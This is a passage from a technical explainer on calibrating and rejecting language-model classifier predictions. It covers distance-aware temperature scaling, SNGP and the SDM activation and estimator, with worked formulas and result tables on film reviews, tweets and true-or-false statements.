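| Distance-aware | 11.5% | 24.3% | 46.5% | 29.0% |

For RoBERTa on CLINC, the correction left all three detection measures unchanged to two decimal places, so the fit probably chose a $\varphi$ at or near zero. The fit used film-review sentences from SST-2 as its OOD examples. These are so unlike requests to an assistant that raw confidence may already have separated the two, leaving nothing for $\varphi$ to improve. CLINC's real out-of-scope requests are much closer to the in-scope ones.

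The IMDb results are weaker evidence about safety, since some of the rejected SST-2 predictions were probably right. The paper doesn't report accuracy together with the share of predictions accepted for any of these tests.

### Using distance to set the temperature

Tomani, Waseda and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond In-Domain Scenarios*, had already used distances to give each image its own temperature:

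$$T(x) = w_0 + \sum_{l} w_l\, d_l(x)$$

Here $d_l(x)$ is a nearest-neighbour distance at layer $l$, and the weights $w_l$ can't be negative. Suppose $w_0$ is 0.8 and only one layer has a nonzero weight, which is 2. An input at distance 0.1 gets a temperature of 1.0, and an input at distance 0.6 gets 2.0. If both inputs have a margin of 2.94, their confidences are 0.95 and 0.81. Inputs very close to the training data can get a temperature below 1, so this method can also correct underconfidence.

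Tomani and colleagues fit the weights on familiar validation data alone, so they need no OOD examples. But the fit can learn to use distance only if the model already tends to be more overconfident on the more distant familiar inputs.

The method was tested only on images, and the benefit varied. Adding distances to temperature scaling lowered ECE, averaged over clean and increasingly corrupted images, from 11.5 to 6.5 for one CIFAR-100 classifier but only from 8.80 to 8.77 for another. For ViT-B, a pre-trained image transformer, average ECE was 3.8 without calibration, 4.2 with temperature scaling and 3.8 with distances added. Combining distances with ensemble temperature scaling did slightly better, at 3.3. *Query2Uncertainty* (2026) applies a related correction to 3D object detection, setting the temperature by how densely the training data cover the region around an input.

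### Building distance into the network

Post-hoc methods have to use the hidden states the network already produces. If fine-tuning has placed unfamiliar texts among familiar ones, the distance between hidden states can't separate them. The spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process (SNGP) is designed to prevent this during training, but it makes two changes to the network and so requires retraining. *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020) introduced the method, and Liu and colleagues later extended it.

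The change to the hidden layers is spectral normalisation, which limits how much a layer can stretch distances. At each training step, it estimates the largest factor by which a weight matrix can lengthen a vector, and scales the matrix down if that factor exceeds a limit $c$. In networks such as transformers, each block adds its output to its input. If the added part differs between two inputs by at most a fraction $\alpha$ of the distance between them, it can't cancel that distance. After $L$ such blocks,

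$$(1-\alpha)^{L}\, d(x,x') \;\le\; \|h(x)-h(x')\| \;\le\; (1+\alpha)^{L}\, d(x,x').$$

This guarantee is loose. With 12 blocks and $\alpha = 0.5$, distances could shrink to 1/4,096 of the original or grow 130-fold. If $\alpha$ is 1 or more, there is no useful lower bound. A very strict limit makes the network too rigid to learn well, so Liu and colleagues choose $c$ by testing on validation data.

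SNGP also replaces the output layer with an approximate Gaussian process. For each input, this layer produces average logits $m(x)$ and a variance $v(x)$ that grows as the hidden state moves away from the training examples. The probabilities are

$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{m(x)}{\sqrt{1+\frac{\pi}{8}\,v(x)}}\right).$$

The denominator works like a separate temperature for each input. With a margin of 2.94, the confidence is 0.95 if the variance is zero. A variance of 10 raises the temperature to 2.2 and lowers the confidence to 0.79. Far from the training data, the average logits also approach zero, which lowers the confidence further.

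Liu and colleagues found that SNGP raised BERT's AUROC for detecting out-of-scope requests on CLINC from 89.7% to 96.9% and lowered its ECE from 2.4 to 1.4, with accuracy almost unchanged. An ensemble of ten ordinary BERT models had an AUROC of 96.4%. The two changes worked best together; the new output layer alone gave an AUROC of 94.1% but raised ECE to 7.5.

Gasparin and Detommaso measured nearly the same AUROC for SNGP, 97.0%, but their unmodified BERT already reached 96.2%. Most of the large gain in the earlier test may therefore come from a weaker baseline. On all four of their dataset shifts, SNGP had a slightly higher ECE than the uncalibrated model. Their settings may partly explain the higher ECE. They used a limit of $c = 6$, which is too high for the distance guarantee, and report one fixed scale for the variance, while Liu and colleagues recommend fitting that scale on held-out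 data.

The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) still ranks SNGP among the strongest single-model methods. Retraining may not always be necessary, though. In *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?* (2026), two post-hoc methods also produced a variance that grew with distance from the training data, but the test was a toy problem with a few clusters of points.

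### Distance and error

All these corrections for single inputs assume that a classifier makes more mistakes on inputs farther from its training data. This assumption can fail because a network can represent a misleading text much like a familiar one. Liu and colleagues point out that adding the word "not" can completely change a sentence's meaning while barely changing its text. If the hidden state also barely changes, a classifier that fails to account for the "not" stays confident in the wrong label. An input can also be far from the training data and still easy to classify, as most of Schmaltz's shuffled film reviews were.

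Even perfect average calibration wouldn't solve this. Suppose misspelled and sarcastic reviews are equally common and all have a raw confidence of 0.99 and $\varphi d = 0.5$, so the correction lowers their confidence to 0.80. If the classifier is right on 96% of the misspelled reviews and 64% of the sarcastic ones, its average accuracy is 80% and the corrected confidence is perfectly calibrated. But a threshold of 0.95 rejects all the misspelled reviews, even though the classifier is more than 95% accurate on them, and a threshold of 0.75 accepts all the sarcastic ones, even though its accuracy on them is below 75%.

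Liu and colleagues recommend using distance from the training data when a shift is likely, and distance from the decision boundary, which the margin reflects, for finding familiar but ambiguous inputs. SNGP and the SDM activation use both, and the SDM activation adds a separate measure of similarity. Methods of this kind differ in how well they track error. *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (2026) compared uncertainty estimates with the extra error a model makes because its training data are limited. The correlation was 0.65 for a variant of SNGP and 0.38 for deep kernel learning, although both put a Gaussian process on top of learned features.

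The link between distance and error is also weak for generated answers. Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models*, note that distance scores work well for BERT-style classifiers but had done worse than trivial baselines at identifying bad generated answers. These scores usually rely on the Mahalanobis distance:

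$$(h-\mu)^{T}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(h-\mu)$$

Here $\mu$ is the average of the reference hidden states and $\Sigma$ describes how they vary. A deviation adds more to the score in directions where the reference states vary less. For example, a deviation of 3 adds 9 to the score if the standard deviation in that direction is 1, but only 1 if the standard deviation is 3.

Vazhentsev and colleagues instead built the reference set from the tokens of good answers only, and measured distances token by token at every layer before averaging them over the answer. They then trained a linear regression to predict answer quality from these distances, optionally adding the answer's probability as an input. This worked substantially better than existing methods on eleven datasets, with Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. The regression needs graded answers to learn which distances go with mistakes, and its output ranks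 answers by quality but isn't a calibrated probability.

Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, tested whether 46 measures of uncertainty, some based on Mahalanobis distance, were higher when models hallucinated on four tasks. They counted a statement as a hallucination if neither the supplied text nor the knowledge expected of the model supported it. The association varied widely and was often weak, and the ranking of the measures changed substantially between tasks and models. They fitted the distance measures on 1,000 examples from the same dataset as the test questions, so the results were mixed even without a shift in inputs. The three models, Mistral-7B and two sizes of Llama 2, are old, and newer ones may behave differently.

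## How the SDM activation replaces softmax

The SDM activation (short for similarity, distance and magnitude) computes a classifier's confidence from three quantities, while softmax uses only the logits. It gives a sharper probability distribution when the training examples nearest to an input share its predicted label, and a flatter one when the input is far from the training data. A separate rule, the SDM estimator, then accepts or rejects each prediction. Schmaltz designed both to work on top of a frozen language model.

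### The adaptor

The language model processes the prompt and the text once and produces a hidden state $h$, which for Phi-3.5-mini is the list of 6,144 numbers described earlier. A small network, the adaptor, compresses this list to 1,000 numbers, $h'$. A linear layer then computes one logit per class:

$$z' = W'^{T}h' + b'$$

Schmaltz describes the compressing layer as a one-dimensional convolutional network with 1,000 filters. Each filter is as wide as the whole hidden state, so it doesn't slide along a sequence as convolutional filters normally do, and the layer works like a fully connected one. For Phi-3.5-mini, the adaptor has about 6 million weights.

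The predicted class is the one with the largest $z'$. This prediction replaces the language model's own "Yes" or "No", and the margin is now the difference between the adaptor's logits. The distance between two texts is the straight-line distance between their compressed lists $h'$.

### Similarity

To find the similarity $q$ of a new input, the method sorts all training examples by their distance from it and counts from the nearest outwards. An example counts if the adaptor classifies it correctly and its label is the one predicted for the new input. Counting stops at the first example that fails:

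$$q = \max\{k : \hat{y}_{(i)} = y_{(i)} = \hat{y} \ \text{ for every } i \le k\}$$

Here $\hat{y}$ is the new input's predicted label, and $\hat{y}_{(i)}$ and $y_{(i)}$ are the predicted and true labels of its $i$-th nearest training example. If the nearest example already fails, $q$ is 0. Suppose the adaptor labels a new review "positive" and its nearest training reviews are these:

| Rank | True label | Adaptor's label | Count so far |
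|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | positive | positive | 1 |
| 2 | positive | positive | 2 |
| 3 | positive | positive | 3 |
| 4 | negative | positive | stop |
| 5 | positive | positive | – |

The similarity is 3. A nearest-neighbour vote over the same five reviews would favour "positive" by four to one, and the fourth review would have little effect. That review matters much more to $q$, because it shows that the adaptor makes this kind of mistake close to the new input.

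The check for correct predictions helps only while the adaptor still misclassifies some of its training examples. An adaptor with 6 million weights could eventually classify all of a few thousand training reviews correctly, and $q$ would then just count neighbours with the same label.

### Distance

The raw distance to the nearest training example has no natural scale, so Schmaltz compares it with the same distance for calibration examples. For each class $c$, let $F_c$ be the share of calibration examples of that class whose nearest training example is at most a given distance away. Then

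$$d = \min_{c}\,\bigl[\,1 - F_c(d_{\text{nearest}})\,\bigr].$$

Despite its name, $d$ is high for inputs close to the training data and low for distant ones. Suppose a new review is 4.0 units from its nearest training review. If 60% of the negative calibration reviews and 45% of the positive ones are farther than 4.0 units from their nearest training reviews, $d$ is 0.45. Taking the minimum is the cautious choice because the new review's true class is unknown. $F_c$ excludes calibration examples with $q = 0$, since Schmaltz treats them as out-of-distribution.

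Because $d$ is a rank, it is often low even on familiar data. If the classes have similar distances, about half of familiar inputs have a $d$ below 0.5 and a tenth have one below 0.1. Lowering confidence in proportion to $d$ alone would therefore penalise many familiar inputs.

The minimum could also cause problems when there are many labels. Suppose almost all the examples of one of CLINC's 150 intents were near-copies of training examples. An ordinary request for any other intent would be farther from its nearest neighbour than those near-copies are from theirs, so $d$ would be 0. This is much less likely in the main experiments, which have only two classes. Schmaltz also applied the method to the four topics of AG News.

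### A temperature for each input

The activation combines the three quantities in one formula:

$$\mathrm{SDM}(z')_i = \frac{(2+q)^{d\,z'_i}}{\sum_{c}(2+q)^{d\,z'_c}}$$

Any positive number $b$ satisfies $b^{x} = e^{x\ln b}$, so the formula is the same as

$$\mathrm{SDM}(z')_i = \frac{e^{\,d\ln(2+q)\,z'_i}}{\sum_{c}e^{\,d\ln(2+q)\,z'_c}}.$$

This is softmax with a separate inverse temperature, $d\ln(2+q)$, for each input. The temperature is therefore

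$$T = \frac{1}{d\,\ln(2+q)}.$$

Ordinary softmax is the special case $d = 1$ and $q = e-2 \approx 0.72$. The 2 in the formula keeps the base above 1 when $q$ is 0, so even then the largest logit gets the highest probability. With two classes and margin $m$, the confidence is

$$\frac{1}{1+(2+q)^{-d\,m}}.$$

The table compares this with plain softmax on the same logits:

| $q$ | $d$ | Margin | Softmax confidence | SDM temperature | SDM confidence |
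|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98 | 0.9 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.24 | 0.9997 |
| 98 | 0.1 | 2 | 0.88 | 2.17 | 0.72 |
| 0 | 0.9 | 2 | 0.88 | 1.60 | 0.78 |
| any | 0 | 2 | 0.88 | infinite | 0.50 |

All four inputs have the same margin, so any single temperature would give them the same confidence. The first is among many training examples that the adaptor gets right. The second has equally good neighbours, but they are unusually far away. The third is close to the training data, but its nearest example has another label or is one the adaptor gets wrong. The fourth is farther from the training data than every calibration example of at least one class, so the SDM activation gives the two labels equal probability regardless of the logits.

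Unlike distance-aware calibration, the activation can also raise confidence, which happens whenever the inverse temperature, $d\ln(2+q)$, is greater than 1. At $d = 0.5$, six matching neighbours are enough, so matches can offset the low $d$ of many familiar inputs. With $q = 0$ the activation always lowers confidence, because $\ln 2$ is only 0.69. The effect of similarity grows slowly once $q$ is large. Going from 0 to 98 matching neighbours multiplies the inverse temperature by 6.6, but going from 98 to 998 multiplies it by only 1.5.

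### The loss

Training changes only the adaptor. For a training example with correct label $y$, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to $y$, with $2+q$ as the base of the logarithm instead of $e$:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log_{\,2+q_n}\mathrm{SDM}(z'_n)_{y_n}$$

The choice of logarithm base in the loss matters most for mislabelled examples. Suppose someone labelled a clearly positive review with $q = 98$ and $d = 0.9$ as negative, and the adaptor predicts "positive" with a margin of 2. With a natural logarithm, its loss would be 8.3, compared with 1.5 for a misclassified review with $q = 0$ and the same distance and margin. With the changed base, the losses are 1.8 and 2.2 respectively, so the annotation error no longer dominates.

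Differentiating the loss for one example shows how much it pushes each logit:

$$\frac{\partial L_n}{\partial z'_i} = d\,\bigl(\mathrm{SDM}(z')_i - \mathbf{1}[i=y]\bigr)$$

The term $\mathbf{1}[i=y]$ is 1 for the correct label and 0 for the others. The push is $d$ times the error in the probability, so an example with $d = 0$ has no influence on the weights until its distance changes. Similarity, $q$, affects the push only by changing the probability. For a correctly classified review with a margin of 1 and $d = 0.9$, a $q$ of 98 gives a confidence of 0.98 and a push of 0.014. If $q$ is 0, the push is 0.31. Ordinary softmax would give a push of 0.27 in both cases.

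Training thus stops increasing the margin early for examples with many good neighbours, which limits the mechanism that Guo and colleagues blamed for overconfidence. Schmaltz calls $q$ and $d$ the regularisers of the training process, meaning that they reduce overfitting.

### Recomputing the neighbours

Gradient descent treats $q$ and $d$ as constants, since it can't differentiate through a search for neighbours. But every change to the adaptor also moves the training examples relative to each other, so the old values soon go out of date. Training alternates between the two:

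1. Train for one epoch (one pass through the training data) with ordinary softmax, by setting $q = e-2$ and $d = 1$ for every example.
2. Recompute $q$ and $d$ for every training example. An example doesn't count as its own neighbour, and its distance is ranked against those of the other training examples, not the calibration set.
3. Train for another epoch with the new values, then return to step 2.

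Schmaltz trains the adaptor for up to 200 epochs and keeps the version from the epoch with the lowest loss on the calibration set, averaged so that each class has equal weight. Schmaltz repeats this ten times, each time with a new random split of the training and calibration data and new starting weights, and keeps the run with the lowest calibration loss.

The method uses the calibration set to help choose among up to 2,000 versions of the adaptor, then to provide the distances for $d$, and later to set the thresholds for accepting predictions. A strict conformal guarantee requires scores that don't depend on the calibration labels, so it doesn't apply here. Choosing the adaptor this way favours versions that happen to do well on the calibration examples, though the resulting bias may be small when there are thousands of them.

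### A large margin can still win

The activation multiplies the margin by $d\ln(2+q)$, so a large enough margin can overcome low similarity. For example, with $q = 0$, $d = 0.9$ and a margin of 10, the confidence is 0.998. A threshold of 0.95 would therefore accept the input, even though the nearest training example has a different label from the prediction or is one the adaptor gets wrong.

Schmaltz (2026), in *Supervised Fine-tuning for Geometry-aware Instruction-following*, acknowledges this weakness. The activation can be overconfident at low to moderate $q$ and $d$ if the logits spike on unusual data. The SDM estimator therefore doesn't rely on the activation's confidence alone. It first computes a rescaled similarity:

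$$q' = \min\bigl(q,\ (2+q)^{\mathrm{SDM}(z')_{\hat{y}}}\bigr)$$

The exponent is the SDM confidence in the predicted label. If it is close to 1, $q'$ is about the same as $q$. If it is 0.5, $q'$ is at most the square root of $2+q$. Because of the minimum, $q'$ never exceeds $q$, however large the margin is.

The estimator accepts a prediction only if $q'$ reaches a cutoff and the confidence reaches a threshold for the predicted class. For film reviews with Phi-3.5-mini, the cutoff was 52.2. Applied to the earlier cases and one new one, it gives:

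| $q$ | $d$ | Margin | SDM confidence | $q'$ | Reaches 52.2? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98 | 0.9 | 2 | 0.9997 | 98 | yes |
| 98 | 0.1 | 2 | 0.72 | 27 | no |
| 0 | 0.9 | 2 | 0.78 | 0 | no |
| 98 | 0 | 2 | 0.50 | 10 | no |
| 0 | 0.9 | 10 | 0.998 | 0 | no |
| 98 | 0.1 | 10 | 0.99 | 96 | yes |

The cutoff blocks the overconfident prediction in the fifth row but not the prediction in the last row, where the input has many matching neighbours and a margin of 10 makes up for its distance. That may be reasonable, since a $d$ of 0.1 is still within the range of familiar data. But it means the estimator guards against spiking logits mainly when $q$ is low. When $q$ is high, distance firmly limits the confidence only at $d = 0$, where it is always 0.5 with two classes.

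An input can reach the cutoff only if its 53 nearest training reviews all have the predicted label and the adaptor classifies all of them correctly. At $q = 53$, the confidence must also be at least 0.987. From $q = 63$ upwards, a confidence of 0.95 is enough to reach the cutoff, so the class threshold becomes the stricter condition.

This makes the estimator sensitive to annotation errors. If 1% of the training labels were wrong at random, a run of 53 neighbours would be free of errors only 59% of the time, so about two in five inputs would fail the cutoff even if the adaptor predicted the true label of every neighbour. Accepted predictions would be no less accurate, but the method would be less informative.

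### Finding the cutoff

The search for the cutoff builds on the special case of label-conditional conformal prediction in which every class threshold is above one half. That condition rarely holds for all inputs, so Schmaltz looks for a subset of the calibration set on which it does:

1. Sort the values of $q'$ in the calibration set, leaving out zeros.
2. Take the lowest value as a trial cutoff and keep only the examples that reach it.
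3. For each true class $c$, find the threshold $\psi_c$. With a target of $\alpha = 0.95$, this is the fifth percentile of the probabilities that the activation gives to the correct label of the remaining examples.
4. If every $\psi_c$ is at least $\alpha$, stop. Otherwise, move to the next value of $q'$ and repeat.

An invented calibration set might give these results along the way:

| Trial cutoff | Negative reviews left | $\psi$ for negative | Positive reviews left | $\psi$ for positive |
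|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 960 | 0.71 | 950 | 0.64 |
| 20 | 850 | 0.93 | 790 | 0.88 |
| 53 | 740 | 0.99 | 620 | 0.96 |

If 53 is the first cutoff at which both thresholds reach 0.95, the search stops there. The estimator then accepts a prediction if $q'$ is at least 53 and the confidence is at least 0.96 for "positive" or 0.99 for "negative".

As in the conformal special case, the estimator accepts and correctly labels about 95% of the remaining reviews in each class, so accuracy among the accepted reviews in each class is at least about 95%.

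There is no matching argument for prediction-conditional accuracy. It requires predictions with an SDM confidence of at least 0.95 to be correct at least 95% of the time, and Schmaltz supports this with experiments.

The search can also fail to find a cutoff that brings every threshold up to $\alpha$, in which case the cutoff is infinite and the estimator rejects every input. Schmaltz interprets this as a sign that the model is too weak or that there is too little data for the chosen target. Temperature scaling always returns a temperature, so it provides no such warning.

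The version of Schmaltz's paper published at the ACL conference allows any target above $1/C$, where $C$ is the number of classes. With four classes, the target could be 0.3, and two labels could both have a probability above that. A later version rules this out by requiring a target above one half. The change makes no difference at a target of 0.95.

That version also describes nested estimators, which sort inputs into several levels instead of giving a single yes or no. The search runs first for the highest target, such as 0.99, then for lower targets on the remaining examples. A new input belongs to the highest level whose conditions it meets, so an operator could automate the top level and have someone check the rest.

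### Sampling error

The search doesn't require a minimum number of examples. In principle, a cutoff that left one confident example in each class would pass, whereas label-conditional conformal prediction would need at least 19 per class for a 95% target. The search also tries many cutoffs and takes the first that passes, without the upper confidence limits that Geifman and El-Yaniv or Angelopoulos and Bates use to pick a threshold. Schmaltz considers the sampling error negligible for the calibration sets in the experiments.

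For practical use, Schmaltz recommends a more cautious variant that lowers $d$ before computing the confidence. The reduction is

$$\epsilon = \sqrt{\frac{1}{2\hat{n}}\ln\frac{2}{1-\alpha}},$$

where $\hat{n}$ stands for the amount of relevant calibration data. To find it, the method counts the calibration examples in each class whose $q'$ is no higher than the new input's, and takes the smallest count. For a target of 0.95 and a count of 1,000, the reduction is 0.04. For a count of 100, it is 0.14, which lowers a $d$ of 0.9 to 0.76 and a $d$ of 0.1 to zero.

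This formula uses a standard inequality with a nonstandard count. Schmaltz assumes that inputs with a higher $q'$ have more calibration data comparable to them, and calls this a prior belief. The reported experiments mostly use the version without the reduction.

An optional ensemble keeps all ten adaptors from training and accepts an input only if they all predict the same label and each accepts it under the cautious rule. This guards against an unlucky split of the data, but it needs ten times the compute of a single adaptor and accepts a smaller share of inputs.

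### What must stay the same under shift

The case for robustness rests on an assumption about the accepted region, meaning the set of inputs that meet both conditions. A shift may change how many inputs fall in this region, but it must not change the accuracy inside it. For each class $c$,

$$P_{\text{new}}(\hat{Y}=Y \mid \text{accepted},\,Y=c) = P_{\text{cal}}(\hat{Y}=Y \mid \text{accepted},\,Y=c),$$

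and likewise for each predicted label. Suppose the estimator accepts 700 of 1,000 familiar reviews and is right on 98% of them. On a batch of tweets it might accept only 100 of 1,000. If the assumption holds, it is still right on about 98 of those. Schmaltz gives the extreme case, in which the share of inputs with $q = 0$ or $d = 0$ grows without limit and the accuracy of accepted predictions stays the same.

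Covariate shift can break this assumption, as it breaks ordinary calibration, by changing the mix of inputs inside the accepted region. If the adaptor is right on 99% of accepted plain reviews and 70% of accepted sarcastic ones, raising the sarcastic share from 5% to 50% lowers accuracy from 97.6% to 84.5%.

The estimator is meant to make such hidden groups rare. If the training data contain sarcastic reviews that the adaptor gets wrong, new sarcastic reviews should land near them and have a low $q$. This works only if the training data contain enough such reviews and the adaptor places the new ones nearby. If a kind of text is absent from the training data, the estimator must detect it by its distance, which fails when its hidden state is close to those of training examples. For example, if the adaptor represents "not a wonderful film" much like "a wonderful film", the first may have a high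 $d$ and hundreds of matching positive neighbours but be wrongly labelled positive.

Concept shift also breaks the assumption. If a shop starts counting three-star reviews as negative, the stored training labels are out of date and $q$ counts agreement with the old rule. Schmaltz acknowledges that detecting such a change requires outside information, and that no method can stay calibrated under every shift.

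Label shift is easier to handle because each threshold comes from examples of one true class, as in label-conditional conformal prediction. Class-conditional accuracy therefore stays the same, but prediction-conditional accuracy can still fall if one class becomes rare.

Operators can't check accuracy inside the region without labels, but they can monitor the share of inputs accepted. A sudden drop from 70% to 10% would be a clear sign of shift. A stable share is weaker evidence that there is no shift, since the misread "not" would still be accepted. Operators can also look up the training documents nearest to an accepted prediction, which Schmaltz presents as a way to interpret the model's output and to decide which new texts to label.

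### Is a trained adaptor post-hoc?

The SDM activation is post-hoc with respect to the language model, whose weights don't change. But the adaptor is a new classifier with about 6 million weights, compared with the single parameter in temperature scaling. It needs a labelled training set as well as a calibration set, and it can change the predicted label.

If an SDM classifier does better than the language model's own temperature-scaled "Yes" and "No" logits, some of the gain may come from training on thousands of labelled reviews rather than from the SDM activation. A fairer baseline is the same kind of adaptor trained with ordinary softmax, followed by temperature scaling or conformal prediction. Schmaltz includes such baselines, with the same architecture and number of training runs.

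The estimator doesn't strictly depend on the trained coordinates. In an additional experiment, Schmaltz searched for neighbours with the language model's own hidden states instead of $h'$. Accepted predictions still met the accuracy target, but the estimator accepted fewer predictions on most datasets.

The method also requires access to hidden states, which many commercial models don't expose. Schmaltz suggests passing such a model's output through an open model and using the open model's hidden states. The confidence then applies to the two models combined. The ACL paper doesn't test this approach.

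### Storage and search

After training, an SDM classifier still needs the 1,000 numbers in $h'$ for every training example, along with the true and predicted labels, whereas a classifier with an ordinary adaptor no longer needs its training data. At four bytes per number, the 18,000 film reviews would take at most 72 megabytes. SNLI's 549,367 training examples would take 2.2 gigabytes.

The SDM activation also compares each new input with all of these examples. For SNLI, that takes about 550 million multiplications, roughly a seventh of what Phi-3.5-mini uses to process a single token. Schmaltz likens this amount of computation to that of the search systems that already supply language models with documents. Training takes more computation, since each epoch compares every training example with every other. The language model runs only once per example, because its hidden states can be saved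 and reused.

Keeping the examples lets an operator add new labelled texts without retraining the adaptor. The additions change $q$ and $d$ but not the predicted labels. Schmaltz also suggests adding examples that fit none of the labels. A flight-booking system, for instance, could store requests for meal vouchers. The adaptor can never classify these correctly, so a new voucher request closest to one of them would have a $q$ of 0.

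The cutoff has to change with the stored data, though. Doubling the number of training examples roughly doubles $q$ for an input in a region where they all match, so a cutoff of 52.2 would then be too lenient. In the fine-tuning study, Schmaltz used 20,000 training examples and a target of 0.99, and the average cutoffs were above 1,000. With runs of neighbours that long, a random annotation error rate of just 0.1% would interrupt about two thirds of them. The study avoided most such errors by labelling its examples with exact text matching, but human annotators are rarely so consistent.

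### The February 2025 version

*Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Universal Verification* (Schmaltz, 2025) introduced the activation with the same formula but a more complicated estimator. Its abstract begins "We solve the neural network robustness problem", whereas the ACL paper claims only that the method is more robust than the alternatives.

The earlier estimator first converts the SDM confidence into a rank $v$, the share of calibration examples of the predicted class whose probability for that label is no higher. Its rescaled similarity is

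$$\tilde{q} = v\,\ln(2+q),$$

which for $q = 98$ and $v = 0.9$ gives 4.1. Cutoffs from the two versions are therefore on different scales. A second small layer, trained on the calibration set, then turns the ranks for all classes into new probabilities. If the top label changes in the process, the estimator rejects the input.

Two further corrections make the estimator more cautious. One allows for the size of the calibration set, much like the optional reduction in the ACL paper. The other allows for differences between training runs by raising the final cutoff, on the assumption that cutoffs from repeated runs follow a Cauchy distribution, a bell-like curve with very heavy tails. With a target of 0.95, the increase is 6.3 times the typical deviation between runs. The ACL paper drops the second layer and the Cauchy correction, which leaves far fewer steps that could go wrong.

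In the February paper, Schmaltz also builds the activation into the language model's training and calls the result an SDM network. This training changes the model's weights, so the method isn't post-hoc.

The two versions also choose the final adaptor differently. The earlier one keeps the adaptor with the highest average $q$ on the calibration set, weighting each class equally. But $q$ depends on a calibration example's predicted label, not its true label, so a wrong prediction surrounded by matching neighbours raises the average. The ACL paper uses the calibration loss, which penalises such a prediction.

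## What the SDM estimator accepts and rejects in tests

Schmaltz compared the SDM estimator with other calibration methods on film reviews, tweets and true-or-false statements. Simpler methods accepted more of the familiar reviews than the SDM estimator did, with the same accuracy, but most of them made far too many mistakes on the tweets.

### The rival methods

The tests used two open language models, Phi-3.5-mini and Mixtral 8x7B, which has 47 billion parameters. Schmaltz left the weights of both unchanged and set the target at 0.95 for every method.

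Four of the comparison methods use the language model's own logits for the answers "Yes" and "No". Raw softmax and temperature scaling accept a prediction if its probability is at least 0.95. The conformal methods APS and RAPS target 95% coverage and accept an input if the prediction set contains exactly one label.

Schmaltz also applied these four methods to a plain adaptor, which matches the SDM adaptor except that its training uses ordinary softmax throughout.

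The remaining method compared with the SDM estimator is a variational Bayesian last layer, which Harrison, Willes and Snoek introduced in 2024. It keeps a range of plausible values for each weight, where an ordinary output layer has only one, and averages the predictions over them. Suppose half of the plausible weights give a review a margin of 4 and the other half a margin of 0. The confidences are 0.98 and 0.50, which average 0.74, whereas the average margin of 2 would give 0.88. Confidence therefore drops when plausible weights give different margins. "Variational" refers to the training, which fits these ranges to the data with a penalty for moving far from a starting assumption. Schmaltz put this layer on a small network with about as many weights as the SDM adaptor.

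### Familiar reviews

The table shows the share of the 1,583 familiar reviews that each method accepted, its accuracy on the reviews it accepted, and the lowest of its four conditional accuracies. A method meets the target only if that lowest accuracy is at least 95%.

| Method | Phi: accepted | Phi: accuracy | Phi: lowest | Mixtral: accepted | Mixtral: accuracy | Mixtral: lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
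| Own logits, softmax | 98% | 93% | 86% | 100% | 93% | 88% |
| Own logits, temperature | 90% | 95% | 91% | 98% | 94% | 90% |
| Own logits, APS | 89% | 96% | 92% | 96% | 95% | 91% |
| Own logits, RAPS | 90% | 95% | 91% | 96% | 95% | 92% |
| Plain adaptor, softmax | 84% | 99% | 99% | 87% | 99% | 99% |
| Plain adaptor, temperature | 83% | 99% | 99% | 84% | 99% | 99% |
| Plain adaptor, APS | 90% | 98% | 98% | 91% | 99% | 98% |
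| Plain adaptor, RAPS | 89% | 98% | 98% | 92% | 98% | 98% |
| Bayesian last layer | 82% | 99% | 99% | 87% | 99% | 99% |
| SDM estimator | 68% | 99% | 99% | 74% | 99% | 98% |

Every method with a trained adaptor or network met the target. The methods that used the models' own logits missed it because both models labelled too many positive reviews as negative.

The SDM estimator accepted the fewest reviews. With Phi, it rejected about 250 more than the plain adaptor with softmax but was no more accurate. The task hardly needed rejection, since Phi's plain adaptor would have met the target by accepting every review. It labelled 96% of them correctly, and its four conditional accuracies were between 95% and 97%.

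### The cutoff as a warning

Schmaltz suggests reading the SDM estimator's similarity cutoff as a sign of how reliable the model is on a task, because it tends to rise as accuracy on the calibration set falls. All the figures in this table come from the calibration sets:

| Task and model | Target | Accuracy without rejection | Cutoff | Accepted share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, Phi | 0.95 | 96% | 52.2 | 69% |
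| Film reviews, Mixtral | 0.95 | 96% | 63.0 | 74% |
| Statements, Phi | 0.95 | 90% | 95.0 | 31% |
| Statements, Mixtral | 0.95 | 91% | none found | 0% |
| Statements, Mixtral | 0.94 | 91% | 134.0 | 46% |

The cutoffs are higher for the harder task, as Schmaltz says. The difference is larger than it looks, because similarity is a count of matching training examples and there were only a third as many statements as reviews. But the pattern doesn't hold within a task. Mixtral was slightly more accurate than Phi on the calibration statements, yet the search found no cutoff for it at a target of 0.95.

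With the target lowered to 0.94, the search found a cutoff, and the accepted share rose from zero to 46%. A failed search can therefore mean that the target is slightly too high, but an operator would learn this only by trying a lower one.

The failed search was still a useful warning. If an operator had ignored it and accepted every Mixtral prediction with an SDM confidence of at least 0.95, the rule would have accepted 73% of the calibration statements and met the target there. But on the shifted test statements, its lowest conditional accuracy would have been 88%.

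On the harder task, the SDM estimator was also less informative than the other methods. With Phi, it accepted 31% of its calibration statements, while the Bayesian last layer accepted 61% of its own and was right on 98% of those it accepted. Both methods' figures are probably slightly optimistic because each method used its calibration set to choose the final network. The separate test set can't provide a better comparison on familiar statements because it is shifted.

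### Tweets

The methods differ much more on the 4,750 tweets:

| Method | Phi: accepted | Phi: accuracy | Phi: lowest | Mixtral: accepted | Mixtral: accuracy | Mixtral: lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own logits, softmax | 96% | 78% | 54% | 99% | 68% | 35% |
| Own logits, temperature | 79% | 84% | 58% | 90% | 71% | 37% |
| Own logits, APS | 77% | 85% | 59% | 77% | 77% | 44% |
| Own logits, RAPS | 77% | 85% | 59% | 77% | 77% | 44% |
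| Plain adaptor, softmax | 9% | 85% | 57% | 10% | 87% | 66% |
| Plain adaptor, temperature | 7% | 87% | 60% | 6% | 91% | 67% |
| Plain adaptor, APS | 32% | 68% | 46% | 32% | 77% | 63% |
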